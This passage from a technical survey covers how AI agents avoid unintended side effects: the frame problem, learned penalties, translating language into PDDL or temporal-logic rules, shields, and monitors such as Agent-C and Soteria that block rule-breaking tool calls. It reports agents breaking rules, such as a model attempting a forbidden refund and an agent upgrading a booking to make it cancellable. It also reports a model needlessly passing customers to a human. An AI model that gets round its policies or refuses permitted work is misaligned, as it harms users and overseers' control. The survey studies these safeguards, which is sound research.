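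| penalty learned from feedback | features that separate harmful cases from harmless ones | answers, corrections or demonstrations | how much task reward the agent may give up |

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation need no list of what must not change, but someone must still judge whether the agent behaves well at a given penalty weight β. Much of this work comes after the agent acts, when the designer watches what it does and adjusts β, whereas a designer who writes rules does most of the work beforehand.

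### The frame problem

Suppose a designer describes a computer with 100 fluents and 20 actions, each of which changes three fluents. In ordinary logic, the statement that *delete* makes *on-disk* false does not imply that the printer is still switched on afterwards. The designer would have to state this separately, as well as every other case where an action does not change a fluent. The description would need 1,940 statements about what stays the same, compared with 60 about what changes. The difficulty of stating all this is called the frame problem.

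Under the STRIPS convention, the designer writes only the 60 statements. But the planner then treats any effect the designer leaves out as if it doesn't happen. If the designer forgets that deleting a folder breaks a website that loads pictures from it, the planner treats the website as still working after the deletion.

The ramification problem is to list every indirect effect of an action, and the qualification problem is to list every condition an action needs in order to work. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives both as reasons why an agent's model of an open environment is always incomplete.

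The STRIPS convention also covers only which facts stay the same, not which facts should. A designer might try to prevent harm with a similar default, requiring everything outside the goal to stay as it was. In the disk example, this rules out every plan. The weaker default of changing as few facts as possible leads the planner to destroy the only copy, as the fluent-preserving plan did.

The designer therefore has to specify which changes matter, and this can depend on combinations of facts. With 100 fluents, there are 100 single facts to protect but 4,950 pairs of the form "A or B", the form used in the rule about the folder and its backup. The designer has to identify the few pairs that matter.

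More design effort helps only up to a point. In their 2021 overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that agents often work in settings unlike those where designers tested them, and that preferences differ between people and cultures. One robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia.

### Asking which features may change

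One way to shorten the list is to assume that nothing may change and then ask about exceptions, as Zhang, Durfee and Singh did in 2018. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent first treats every feature it is unsure about as locked and looks for a policy that changes none of them. If it finds one, it follows that policy without asking the user anything. Otherwise, it asks the user about a limited number of features, unlocks those the user allows it to change, and plans again.

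The agent chooses its questions by minimax regret. A question's regret is how much more the agent could have earned by asking a different one, and the agent asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest.

For example, suppose an agent can free enough disk space either by deleting an old log archive in one step or by moving a photo collection to another disk in four. With the usual reward and step costs, these plans are worth 19 and 16. The agent may ask the user about only one of them. If it asks about the photos, the user might refuse when they would have allowed it to delete the archive, which gives a regret of 19. The agent therefore asks about the archive, which limits the largest possible regret to 16.

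An agent that considered only its worst possible return could not choose between the questions, because the user might forbid both changes, and the agent would then earn 0 whichever question it asked. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares maximising the worst-case return with minimax regret for an agent that asks people about an unknown reward function. Minimax regret led to much better policies but took considerably longer to compute.

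In 2020, Zhang and colleagues extended their method to recognise when no acceptable policy exists, in which case the agent stops work. To establish this, the agent must find a set of features that the user has refused to let it change, such that every policy changes at least one of them. Finding such a set is a version of the set-cover problem from computer science. Stopping suits a rule that takes priority over the task, but Saisubramanian and colleagues object that it does not suit a user who would accept some dirt on a rug to get a box moved.

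The user must also be able to understand the questions. An agent's features may not match the way people think about a room or a disk. According to the 2021 overview, finding features that people can interpret is largely an open problem.

### Learning a penalty within a permitted loss

Saisubramanian and colleagues start from the opposite default. Their agent knows nothing about side effects at first, and its task has priority. The user sets the slack, δ, which is how much expected task reward the agent may give up to cause less damage. The slack is in the same units as the task reward, so the user doesn't have to convert the cost of cleaning a rug into time spent pushing a box, as they would to set a penalty weight.

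The agent collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again. In a state *s*, it may choose only an action *a* for which

max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − γ)δ

where *Q*<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the best task return the agent can expect after taking *a*. From these actions, it chooses those with the lowest predicted penalties over the whole run. A loss of (1 − γ)δ at every step adds up to δ after discounting, so the total loss cannot exceed the slack.

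Once the agent has learned which actions do damage, an algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids all damage. It finds the best task return with all actions available, finds the best return without the harmful actions, and takes the difference. If the agent cannot do the task without harmful actions, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

In the disk example, with the paper's discount factor of 0.95, deleting the folder immediately is worth 19. If backing up is a single action with a reward of −5, backing up first is worth −5 + 0.95 × 19 = 13.05, so the algorithm returns a slack of 5.95.

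But taken literally, the test for each action would still rule out the backup. It allows a loss of only 0.05 × 5.95, or about 0.3, in any one state, but the first choice incurs the whole loss of 5.95. The user would have to raise δ to 119 before the agent could make a backup. In the paper's experiments, damage did tend to fall as the slack rose from 40% to 100% of the calculated value, with little effect on the task.

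They compared six kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| exact penalties | the size of the penalty for randomly chosen actions | people rarely know exact numbers |
| strict approval | "no" to any randomly chosen action that does damage | mild and severe damage look the same |
| lenient approval | "no" only to actions that do severe damage | the agent never learns about mild damage |
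| corrections | a better action whenever it does something unacceptable | a person has to watch constantly |
| demonstrations | complete runs of the task | no information about states outside those runs |
| exploration | penalties for actions it tries itself | unsafe in some real settings, and a simulator needs someone to specify the penalties |

Approval, corrections and demonstrations do not show how large a penalty should be, so the agent assigns the same fixed penalty to every action it classifies as unacceptable.

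The experiments used 15×15 grids. In one set, a robot pushed a box across a floor where some surfaces carried a penalty of 5 and others a penalty of 10. In the other, a car incurred a penalty of 5 for driving through a puddle at high speed, or 10 if pedestrians were nearby. An oracle that gave correct answers took the place of a real person.

Where the agent could avoid all damage, it needed the least feedback when it learned from corrections. Exact penalties and strict approval reduced damage considerably after 500 answers. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always reduce the damage further. Where some damage was unavoidable, strict approval did worse than before, because the agent could not tell which action would do the least harm.

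Five hundred answers is a lot to ask of a person for this result. In the box world, the penalty depended only on whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on. A designer who had thought of the problem could have written the rule in one line of PDDL3. Feedback is more useful when nobody anticipated the damage but people can recognise it when they see it.

The agent also needs the right features to learn from. When the researchers removed the surface type from the agent's state, pushing the box over a rug looked the same as pushing it over a bare floor. The feedback then seemed inconsistent, and the agent caused more damage.

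### Inferring what people want

People may find it easier to demonstrate a task than to supervise an agent. The method in Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments compares each demonstration with what the agent would have done. Wherever the two differ, the agent assumes its own action would have caused damage.

Suppose the owner of the disk backs up the folder and then deletes it. An agent that would have deleted the folder straight away learns not to delete it without a backup. But if the owner had only renamed the folder before deleting it, the agent would have learned not to delete it under its old name, although the name makes no difference. This can happen because a demonstration shows only one of the actions that may be acceptable in a given state. The demonstrated behaviour may also perform worse on the agent's main task than the slack allows, in which case the agent cannot adopt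 it.

Saisubramanian and colleagues review two other methods that use different sources of evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) treat the designer's reward function as if it were a set of demonstrations. The agent assumes that the designer may have left something out and infers the reward the designer probably intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not scale to large, complex settings.

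Shah and colleagues (2019) infer what people want from the state of the environment before the agent acts. They assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase is still intact in a busy room, for example, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. This method draws conclusions about particular objects, rather than relying on Amodei and colleagues' general expectation that side effects are bad on average. But the evidence can be ambiguous. A disk that has held a folder for ten years looks the same whether the folder is precious or forgotten.

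### Changing the environment

People can also reduce damage without teaching the agent anything. In environment shaping, the second method that Saisubramanian and colleagues propose, a person makes small changes to the agent's surroundings, such as removing the rug. The owner of the disk could turn on automatic backups. Then deleting a folder would do no harm, and nobody would need to write a rule about it.

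The process has four steps:

1. The agent plans its task as usual and shares some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the damage from these runs. If it is within a tolerance they have set, the process ends.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change with the highest utility, which is the expected reduction in the penalty minus the cost of making the change. This estimate assumes that the agent will go on behaving as it does now.
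4. The agent plans again in the changed environment. If it can no longer do the task within its slack, the person reverses the change and tries another.

The process also ends when the person has tried every change, or when making no change has the highest utility. The person then keeps the arrangement that caused the least damage. It does no more damage than the original, but the damage may still exceed the tolerance.

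Shaping can prevent damage that the agent has no way to avoid, as when a rug covers the whole floor. It also works for agents whose models are too narrow to learn about the damage. But the person has to control the environment and predict the agent's behaviour from a few runs. They also have to measure the effort of moving a rug in the same units as the damage to it, a conversion that the slack was meant to avoid.

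### Translating ordinary language into rules

Many people who can't write PDDL or temporal logic can still say what they want to protect. A language model can translate what they say into formal constraints, which a planner can then enforce. But the planner's guarantee covers only the constraints the model wrote, so if the translation is wrong, a plan can satisfy all of them and still do damage.

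*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested such translations on a set of 145,918 PDDL problems with English descriptions. Its program turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, and adds every fact that must be true whenever the agent reaches the goal. It then checks whether some matching of the objects makes the model's graph identical to the correct one. Of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the correct problem.

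*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found the same pattern in temporal logic. Leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. For PDDL, the survey reports that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations are correct. Both figures come from *Planetarium*, the lower for GPT-4o without further training and the higher for the best fine-tuned model. They therefore describe older models, and they cover only starting states and goals in three simple domains, not rules about what must stay the same.

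Part of the difficulty is that ordinary sentences are ambiguous. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. An instruction to keep a folder on the disk until it has a backup is ambiguous too. With G for "always" and U for "until", two possible translations are:

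- G(*on-disk* ∨ *backed-up*)
- *on-disk* U *backed-up*

The second formula requires a backup to exist at some point, so an agent that refuses the task and leaves the disk alone breaks the rule. Like `sometime-before`, it also stops protecting the data once a backup has existed. The first formula has neither problem.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, found similar errors in translations of 112 requirements for two spacecraft systems. Under one requirement, a value would apply "unless" either of two events occurred. GPT-4o made the absence of both events a condition for applying the value, but the value was meant to hold until one of them happened. In another formula, it required something to happen immediately that only had to happen eventually. GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic facts in the requirements but often combined them wrongly.

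The Req2LTL tool uses a language model to break each requirement into a tree of conditions, time relations and basic facts. Fixed rules then convert the tree into a formula. The table gives the results with GPT-4o.

| Method | Right meaning | Valid formula |
|---|---|---|
| ask for the formula directly | 43.8% | 89.3% |
| NL2TL, the best earlier method | 65.2% | 94.6% |
| Req2LTL | 88.4% | 100% |
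| Req2LTL without the tree | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| Req2LTL, building the tree in one step | 58.9% | 94.6% |
| Req2LTL without checks on the tree | 84.8% | 90.2% |

Req2LTL and NL2TL were both right about 95% of the time on short academic examples. The spacecraft requirements were nearly three times as long on average and far more likely to nest one condition inside another. Even Req2LTL got 13 of the 112 formulas wrong. The tool can draw the tree so that engineers can look for mistakes, but Ma and colleagues switched this option off for these tests.

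Smaller models that people can run on their own computers make more mistakes. Andresel and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on 70 short requirements and found that it wrote valid formulas 95.7% of the time and correct ones 68.5% of the time. Adding the grammar of temporal logic to the instructions reduced these figures to 57.1% and 34.2%.

### Adding one rule to a planning problem

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the side-effect problem. It added a one-sentence constraint to each of 100 problems about stacking blocks and 100 about finding a coin in a house. Some constraints changed the starting state or the goal. Others restricted the agent's actions or the states it could pass through, for example by forbidding stacks above a certain height.

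The table gives the percentage of correct plans for the block problems, first without the constraint and then with it. In the last two columns, the model wrote the problem without the constraint, then edited it to add the constraint, and a planner found the plan.

| Model | Model writes the plan | Model writes ordinary PDDL | Model writes PDDL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 → 59 | 97 → 74 | 100 → 61 |
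| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 → 54 | 75 → 42 | 61 → 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 92 → 48 | 66 → 37 | 73 → 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 33 → 17 |

Every model produced far fewer correct plans when one more sentence was added. When Gemini 3 Flash could also revise its work in response to error messages, its results with the constraint rose to 76% in ordinary PDDL and 74% in PDDL3.

PDDL3 might seem the easier language for this. One constraint in the coin problems was "You must visit the corridor before the pantry." In PDDL3, a single line can express it:

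`(sometime-before (at pantry) (at corridor))`

The ordinary PDDL solution by Huang and colleagues needed three new predicates, an extra precondition for moving and an extra effect. Yet most models did no better with PDDL3, and they did worst on constraints about the states a plan passes through, which PDDL3 was designed to express. Huang and colleagues think the models had seen little PDDL3 in training. Some constraints in their test need new predicates even in PDDL3.

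The gap was wider on harder problems. With 50 blocks, adding the constraint reduced the number of correct plans from the better DeepSeek models by more than half. When the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless labels, the constraint reduced the number by at least two-thirds for every model that wrote PDDL. Without a constraint, the PDDL method had worked well with the meaningless labels.

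### Why planners do not catch missing rules

Newer systems send error messages from a parser or planner back to the language model so it can correct its work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues combined this feedback with fine-tuning in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026). They solved each problem the model wrote and compared the plan with a plan for the correct problem.

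| Model | Agreement before training | After fine-tuning | With planner feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.6% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.9% | 56.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.3% | 30.5% | 38.4% |

Training produced nearly all the improvement in the first three models. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS worse, and the feedback only made up for that loss.

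*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model more freedom. The agent writes both the action model and the problem, and decides when to call a syntax checker, a planner or a second model that criticises the plan. In four domains set aside for testing, it produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems. Adaptations of earlier translation methods managed at most 45.3%, and language models that wrote plans directly at most 74.5%.

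These results are far better than 24.8%, but they measure something else. Laule and colleagues counted a plan as successful if every action was possible and the final state met the goal, so a plan that broke a vase on the way would pass. They don't claim that the agent's PDDL means the same as the original.

Planner feedback is especially poor at catching errors about side effects. If the model leaves out a road that a truck needs, the planner finds no route and the mistake is obvious. But if it leaves out `(always (or (on-disk) (backed-up)))`, the planner still finds a plan, which deletes the only copy. Removing a constraint can only add acceptable plans, so a planning failure never reveals that one is missing. Jiang and colleagues' system starts a repair only after the parser or the planner fails.

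Repairs could also remove a correct rule. When the agent has no way to back up the folder, the rule leaves no acceptable plan, and the planner should fail. A language model that keeps editing until the planner succeeds might weaken the rule. Jiang and colleagues could not test for this, because they kept only solvable problems in their benchmark.

Andresel and colleagues' tool looks for rules that cannot all be true together and shows the user which ones conflict. This check has the same gap, because a missing rule causes no conflict and a rule that is too weak usually doesn't either.

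*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that can catch some omissions. After the parser, planner and plan validator have approved a problem, a language model compares it with the original description and lists any mismatches. But problems that passed every check often still differed from the reference versions. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote problems that often passed but matched the references less consistently, especially when they involved time or numerical quantities. Some of the differences may be harmless, since problems written differently can mean the same thing. The researchers could test for equal meaning in only a few domains.

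This comparison can find a rule the language model dropped, but not one the user never stated. If the owner asks only for 40 GB of free space, the description and the PDDL agree, and the plan that deletes the folder passes every check.

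## Systems that combine a planner with a learned model

A PDDL3 planner searches only for plans that satisfy the written rules. A learned model, such as a reinforcement learner or a language model, may break the rules even when its instructions include them. Engineers can add the rules at three points.

| When the rule acts | What goes in | What the program checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
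| during execution | the rule, the actions so far and the next proposed action | whether the action would break the rule | the program blocks or replaces the action |
| before execution | the rule, a description of the actions and a whole plan | whether any run of the plan could break the rule | the model repairs the plan |
| in training | the rule and the model's plans for practice problems | whether each plan breaks the rule | the model gets a lower reward |

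A check before or during execution can stop a violation. Training can only make violations less likely.

### How to compute a shield

The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues designed for reinforcement learners acts during execution, but a program computes it beforehand:

1. The program translates the rule, written in linear temporal logic, into an automaton that reads the run step by step and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule.
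2. It combines the automaton with a coarse model of the environment, which lists the states that could follow each action. The probabilities of these states do not matter.
3. It starts with the set W of all combined states except the error states. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead outside W. Each removal can doom further states, so the program repeats this step until W stops shrinking.
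4. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions whose possible results all lie in W.

If the starting state drops out of W, no shield can guarantee the rule. Otherwise the agent always has at least one allowed action.

Suppose the disk agent can also move the folder to a recycle bin, which the operating system may empty at any moment. A folder in the bin is still on the disk, so the move does not break the rule that a copy must always exist. But if there is no backup, the system may delete the only copy before the agent can restore it. Step 3 removes from W the state where the folder is in the bin and has no backup, so the shield blocks the move until a backup exists.

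This kind of shield does not help the agent finish its task. It would let the agent eject the backup tape before making a backup, because the data stay safe as long as the agent then does nothing. The traps that Steinmetz and colleagues studied cover this case because their definition includes the goal.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer also decides how to reward the learner. Penalizing the learner for its original choice teaches it to choose differently. If it instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, it may never stop choosing the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

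The rule can also be learned from data. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of acceptable driving to create bad examples, such as speeding and tailgating. A program then searched for a temporal-logic formula over measured quantities, such as speed and distance, that separated the acceptable examples from the bad ones. People chose which alterations counted as worse, but the program learned the thresholds from the data. From recordings of robots on pavements, for example, it learned a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres.

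Their shield predicts the next five steps for each action the agent could take. If the agent's choice would break the rule while a pedestrian or vehicle is close, the shield substitutes the action with the largest safety margin. In a driving benchmark, it reduced a model's collisions from 14 to 4 and its total infractions from 20 to 7, while the overall driving score rose slightly. This shield has no counterpart to W, so the agent can reach a state where every available action breaks the rule, which may be one reason four collisions remained.

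### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt rewards a learner for following a rule but doesn't prevent it from breaking the rule. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 and named it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic and attaches a reward to it. A program turns the rule into an automaton and adds the automaton's current state to the learner's observations, so the learner has a record of how far it has complied. The learner maximises the sum of its own reward and the bolt's.

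In the disk example with reliable tapes, suppose the bolt gives a reward of 10 for a run in which a copy always exists. The total reward is then 24 for backing up first, 19 for deleting outright and 10 for refusing. A penalty of 10 for losing the data gives the same ranking. Deleting still ranks above refusing, so an agent without a backup tool would delete the only copy.

### Checking a language model's tool calls

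A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, each with a name and arguments. Agent-C, the program that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, developed, checks each call before the tool runs. Developers write the rules in a small language. `Before` requires an earlier call whenever a certain call occurs, `After` requires a later one, and `Forall` sets a condition on every call to a tool. A rule for the disk agent could be:

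`Before(delete(folder = f1), True, back_up(folder = f2), f1 == f2)`

The agent may delete a folder only after a call to back it up. `True` means the rule applies to every folder. Like PDDL3's `sometime-before`, this rule allows the deletion even if someone has since erased the backup. To prevent that, the developer can add a condition on the current state of the tools, such as that a backup exists now. The tools' developers have to supply the functions that read this state.

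Agent-C keeps a record of all calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates the record and the rules into logic. An automatic solver then checks whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, it can rewind the text to the start of the call and generate a different one. With most commercial models, it has to resend the whole prompt. After a set number of failures, it records an error message, which the model receives on its next turn.

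The solver establishes only that the run could logically end with every rule satisfied. Suppose an `After` rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C allows the agent to open a file, because a call to close it could follow. If the model then stops without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run with an error. Kamath and colleagues therefore prove only that runs ending without this error obey the rules. They also assume that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

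Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table gives the share of runs that followed the rules and the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking them.

| Model | Followed the rules: alone | Followed the rules: with Agent-C | Completed: alone | Completed: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

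In one scenario, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. Open-weight models gained more from Agent-C because they followed the rules only 38% of the time on average without a safeguard.

### Using a planner to supply missing steps

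When Agent-C rejects a call, the language model has to find an alternative. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes SCLPlan, a robot system that uses a planner for this instead. An engineer writes a PDDL action model, and a language model turns the user's request into a goal. The planner first tries to solve the whole task. If it cannot, perhaps because the robot has not yet found an object, the language model proposes the next action and the planner checks its preconditions. If any are false, the planner looks for actions that would make them true, and the robot takes those first.

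On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-4o mini alone succeeded 35% of the time. Checking and repairing preconditions raised this to 81%, and also letting the symbolic planner attempt the whole task raised it to 99%. In tests with GPT-4o on a real four-legged robot, the combined system completed all ten tasks, the language model alone completed five, and the symbolic planner alone completed three.

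These gains come from avoiding impossible actions, not harmful ones. In the disk example, *delete* requires only *on-disk*, so SCLPlan would allow it. But TCORE, which compiles PDDL3 rules into preconditions, would add *backed-up* to *delete*'s preconditions. SCLPlan's planner would then find that this precondition is unmet and insert *back up*. Byrd and colleagues did not test rules of this kind.

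### Verifying a whole plan with Soteria

When an agent's actions are checked one at a time, its earlier steps can leave it with no acceptable way to continue. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write a complete plan, which is verified before any tool runs.

Soteria uses two kinds of rule. A tool contract specifies what a tool requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output. A policy rule restricts the sequence of calls, for example by requiring an airline's agent to check that no flight on a booking has flown before cancelling the booking. A language model drafts both kinds from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then check the drafts against the policy, clause by clause, and add any missing rules. They look for every rule about changing data where a record of tool calls can show whether the agent followed it, so the check may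 not cover rules such as those about what the agent tells a customer.

This took a few hours for each of three test domains and produced 98 formulas in total. The review did not catch every mistake, and He and colleagues corrected more rules and added missing ones while auditing their results.

The model writes its plan as a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the task. Each connection between stages can include one tool call and has a guard, a condition that the data collected so far must meet before the agent can follow that connection. In a plan to cancel a booking, the agent might look up the booking, calculate its age, and then cancel it if it is at most 24 hours old or refuse otherwise. For common procedures such as refunds, the model can insert sub-plans that have already passed verification.

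Soteria uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, for three checks. Σ(*s*) stands for everything known about the plan's data on arrival at stage *s*.

- Tool contracts: every call must meet the tool's requirements. For a tool *a* behind a guard *g*, the verifier has to prove that Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* implies *P*<sub>*a*</sub>, the tool's precondition.
- Progress: the agent must be able to reach every stage, and must never get stuck at one. The verifier has to prove that Σ(*s*) implies *g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g*<sub>*n*</sub>, so that at least one way out is always open.
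- Policy compliance: every path through the plan must satisfy every policy rule. The verifier records the order of the calls along each path, their inputs and results, and which results each value came from.

The cancellation plan above fails the policy check because no path checks for flights already flown. Soteria returns the failed rule to the model, which has up to eight retries to repair the plan. If no version passes completely, the agent proceeds with the best partly verified plan, along with a warning about the unproved rules.

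A verified plan does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the language model carrying it out may depart from it. A run-time monitor therefore checks each call against the contracts and policy rules, and blocks any call that would break them. Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it, and the monitor checks these at the end of the task. If a tool's output contradicts its contract, the run stops, because the proof relied on that contract.

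When an action is blocked, the model receives the reason and a simplified version of the plan showing the remaining steps. It can then choose another route, or use its own reasoning if the plan offers none. It may also take steps outside the plan, such as looking up a second booking, as long as they break no rule. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan.

### What Soteria's results mean

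He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks, of which 50 were for an airline, 114 were for a shop, and 43 involved files, documents and a computer terminal. The baselines were the same four language models, run either without a safeguard or with one of three existing safeguards. Every run with Soteria followed the rules, whichever model it used, while the best baseline followed them in 93% of runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed without a violation, first for the best baseline and then for Soteria.

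| Model | Airline | Shop | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Some of these gains arise because a task with a violation counts as a failure. If violations are ignored, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard completed 30.2% of the file and document tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without one completed 16.3%. Both completed fewer with Soteria. Many of the violations on these tasks involved writing a file without first looking at the folder or without reading the file back afterwards.

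The large gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in the shop has a different cause. Without a safeguard, the model completed only 53.5% of the shop tasks, even ignoring violations. It often failed because it collected all the necessary information and then passed the customer to a human. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when.

Most of these results come from a single attempt per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8%. AgentSpec, an existing monitor that also uses written rules, averaged 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

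The perfect conformance comes from the monitor. On the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4 mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding sub-plans made little difference, but adding the monitor reduced both numbers to zero. The monitor enforces the same rules that define conformance, so there should be no violations if it works correctly.

Conformance means obeying the written rules, which may not cover every harm. In one airline test, an agent without a safeguard upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, but none of their published rules on cancelling or changing bookings forbids it. An agent could conform perfectly and still upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that none of its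 flights had been flown, and cancel it.

### Turning a rule into a training reward

Checks during execution take time and computing power, especially if a model keeps proposing plans that fail. Two projects therefore use PDDL3 rules to train the model. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan and colleagues) first trains language models to imitate plans that passed the VAL checker. The model then writes eight plans for each practice problem, and VAL's result for each plan determines its reward. Training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for models small enough to run on a robot's own computer.

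| Result of the check | Reward in SafeGen-LLM | Reward in SLoSa |
|---|---|---|
| valid plan | 1 | 1 |
| safe, but does not reach the goal | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| includes an impossible action | −0.6 to −0.3 | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| breaks a safety rule | −0.9 to −0.6 | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| unreadable | −1 | −1 |

Fan and colleagues treat a broken safety rule as worse than an impossible action because the designer stated the rule explicitly. Xu and colleagues treat an impossible action as worse because it leaves no complete run to check for safety.

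Within each range, the reward depends on progress, not on the amount of damage. When a plan breaks a rule, SafeGen-LLM compares the step at which this first happens with the length of a correct plan. SLoSa uses a classical planner to measure how much closer the agent has come to the goal.

The disk example shows how these rewards differ from a hard rule. A correct plan has two steps. Deleting the folder straight away breaks the rule at the first step, so SafeGen-LLM's formula gives it −0.75, while doing nothing gets −0.4. In SLoSa, deleting the folder gets −0.4, the best reward in its range, because it reaches the goal, while doing nothing gets −0.2.

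Both methods rank refusal above breaking the rule, as Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` does. But if an attempt will either succeed or destroy the data in this way, it has a higher average reward than refusing when its chance of success is above 20% in SafeGen-LLM or about 14% in SLoSa. A hard rule would forbid an attempt with an 80% chance of losing the data. In training, the declared rule becomes a penalty that a high enough chance of success can outweigh. The models also get no practice at refusing impossible tasks, because both projects kept only problems with an acceptable plan.

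### Results with and without a final check

SafeGen-LLM's best model, based on Qwen3-14B, wrote valid plans for 88% to 100% of new problems, depending on the domain, and broke a safety rule in at most 2%. A smaller model based on Llama 8B wrote valid plans for 78% to 94%, with violations in up to 4%. When Fan and colleagues restated the problems for the Qwen model in ordinary language or another data format, violations rose to 8% in the block-stacking domain. All the test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems.

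SLoSa's three models wrote valid plans for 70.5% to 76% of problems and broke safety rules in at most 0.5%. The safety figure is low partly because the program tests the safety rules only if the plan is readable and every action in it is possible, and 18.5% to 27.5% of the plans failed before that point. GPT-5.6 Sol, without special training, broke a safety rule in 0.5% of its plans, but 73% of its plans included an impossible action.

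A separate test by Xu and colleagues is more informative, because it considers only plans that reach the goal. They trained three versions of one model by imitation alone, with different practice problems:

| Practice problems | Valid plans | Plans that break a rule, among those that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| no safety rules | 3.5% | 80% |
| safety rules, half of which do not affect the usual plan | 53% | 5.4% |
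| only safety rules that rule out the usual plan | 59% | 0.8% |

A model can learn to follow rules from examples, and it learns best when the rules change what it has to do. But it still violates some rules, so compliance is guaranteed only if a program checks every plan before execution. Both teams tested this with SafePilot, which returns the checker's error to the model so it can try again. With SafePilot, the Qwen version of SafeGen-LLM solved 97.5% of problems in an average of 1.16 attempts. The same model without safety training solved only 25%.

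Xu and colleagues also used this arrangement with a real robot arm that stacks blocks. In 30 trials with their fully trained model, 19 plans passed the check, and the arm did not carry out the other 11. It completed 14 of the 19. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach the top of the stack. The symbolic check covered neither problem. A vision-language model had written the formal problem and its safety rules from photographs and a description, so the check also depended on how accurate that translation was.

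### Dangers that no rule mentions

A language model might avoid some harms that nobody has written down, because it has learned a lot about the world. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* tested this with 23 models. Each received a PDDL problem that included relevant facts, such as a child standing near a table, but not the rules for when an action was dangerous. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife near a child. It can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps the knife away from the child.

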